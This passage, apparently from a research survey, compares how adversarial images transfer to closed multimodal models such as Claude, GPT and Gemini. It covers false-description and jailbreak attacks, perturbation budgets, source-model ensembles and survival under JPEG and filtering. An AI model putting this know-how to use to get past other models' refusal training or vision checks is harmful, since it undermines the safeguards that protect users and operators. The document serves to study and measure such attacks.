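*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) also reports high success rates on closed models, with 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tests altered pictures on GPT, Gemini and Claude models through their ordinary browser interfaces, so the pictures undergo any resizing the services apply. In one example, all three models describe a panda as a dog. A few such examples show that an attack can survive a service's full processing, but they don't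 establish a success rate.

### Why the results conflict

The attack's goal probably explains most of the conflict. To produce a false description, an attack only has to make the vision encoder misread the picture, and the language model can then work normally. For a jailbreak, the picture must also overcome the language model's training to refuse. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that false descriptions arise early in the process. Letting the victim model reason before answering barely changed the success rate of the paper's attack, FRA-Attack, which went from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4.

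Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image jailbreaks also fail to transfer because pictures give the attacker too much freedom. There are about 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens but about 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures of the size they used, so an attack can easily find a picture that exploits peculiarities of its source model. But this freedom can't be the whole explanation, because attacks that cause false descriptions do transfer, even though a 224 by 224 picture has more than 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ altered versions within a budget of 16/255.

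The judge matters most for jailbreaks. Niu and colleagues claimed that their image jailbreaks transferred to other open models. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, that study counted any answer that didn't begin with a standard refusal as a success, even nonsense, and gave no rates for the same requests without the attack. The claimed rate of about 25% on LLaVA was close to what Schaeffer and colleagues saw without an adversarial image. When the goal is a false description, the success rate without an attack is usually near zero. The weakest attack in the comparison by Jia and colleagues succeeded on only 0.1% of pairs on average, so high rates for false descriptions must come from the attacks.

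Gemma-3-27B may be an exception. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, four weak attacks that scored 0–2% on every other victim scored 9–16% on Gemma. Perhaps Gemma describes pictures in such general terms that unrelated pictures often get similar descriptions. If so, FRA-Attack's 28.0% on Gemma may overstate the attack's effect.

The perturbation budget can greatly change an attack's success rate. AdvDiffVLM, an attack that uses a diffusion model, succeeded on 1.0% of pairs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Yuan and colleagues held it to 16/255, and on 27.7% when Jia and colleagues ran it without that limit. M-Attack-V2 had the same budget in both studies, and its success rates on the same model were 62.9% and 63.0%.

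Using fewer source models also weakens these attacks. Yuan and colleagues normally used three versions of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. When they used only the ViT-B/16 version, FRA-Attack's success fell from 44.5% to 6.0% on GPT-5.4 and from 50.8% to 14.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. The single-source figures probably come from only 100 pairs, but the drops are too large to be due to chance. The change also removed the largest of the three versions, which may explain part of the drop.

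Jailbreak images made on eight models failed to transfer, which shows that more source models help only if they share something with the victim. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) attributes the weak transfer of earlier methods to their use of only the source model's final layer, which makes the attack overfit to that model. Owners of closed models don't disclose their vision encoders, so researchers can't check how closely they resemble CLIP, but the high success rates suggest that these encoders and CLIP respond to many of the same features.

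### Compression and resizing

Attacks on vision-language models also differ greatly in how well they survive preprocessing. In *Seeing No Evil* (2026), the success rate of jailbreak images on their own source model, Qwen-VL, fell from 92% to 6% after JPEG compression at quality 90 and to 10% after a resize to nine tenths of the original size. Jia and colleagues found much smaller losses for false descriptions, averaged over six closed models and 100 pairs per model:

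| Preprocessing | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Reduction to 4 bits | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 pixels | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO (a learned purifier) | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |

These rates measure g(T(x')), so they reflect both transfer and survival of preprocessing. IAU-FOA keeps about 94% of its success after JPEG and 71% after the median filter, while M-Attack-V2 keeps 87% and 54%. The attacks that transfer better also survive preprocessing better here, as many did against ViT and DiffPure. Without preprocessing, all three rates are about 10 points higher on these 100 pairs than on the full 1,000, so these pairs were probably easier than average.

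### Measuring all three on the same examples

For text, Jain and colleagues come closest to testing all three properties together. They apparently tested the same strings on the source models, the other models, the perplexity filter and the paraphraser. But they report only a separate rate for each test, not the share of strings that pass them all.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) tests image attacks on how confident a model appears to be. It reports a strong effect on the source model, weak transfer to three other models, and results for five simple purifiers. After JPEG compression at quality 50, the attacker retained between 38% and 76% of its ability to shift the confidence. The transfer test instead measures how much worse the confidence becomes at separating right answers from wrong ones, so its results aren't directly comparable with the purifier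 results.

Attacks that aim for a false description raise a further difficulty. The source is often a vision encoder, which produces no text to judge, so an experimenter can only measure how close its features are to the target's. This measure is not an exact equivalent of the misclassification rate on the source.

Separate studies have measured M-Attack-V2's visibility, transferability and success after JPEG compression, but no one has shown that the same images go unnoticed by people, transfer to other models and still work after compression.
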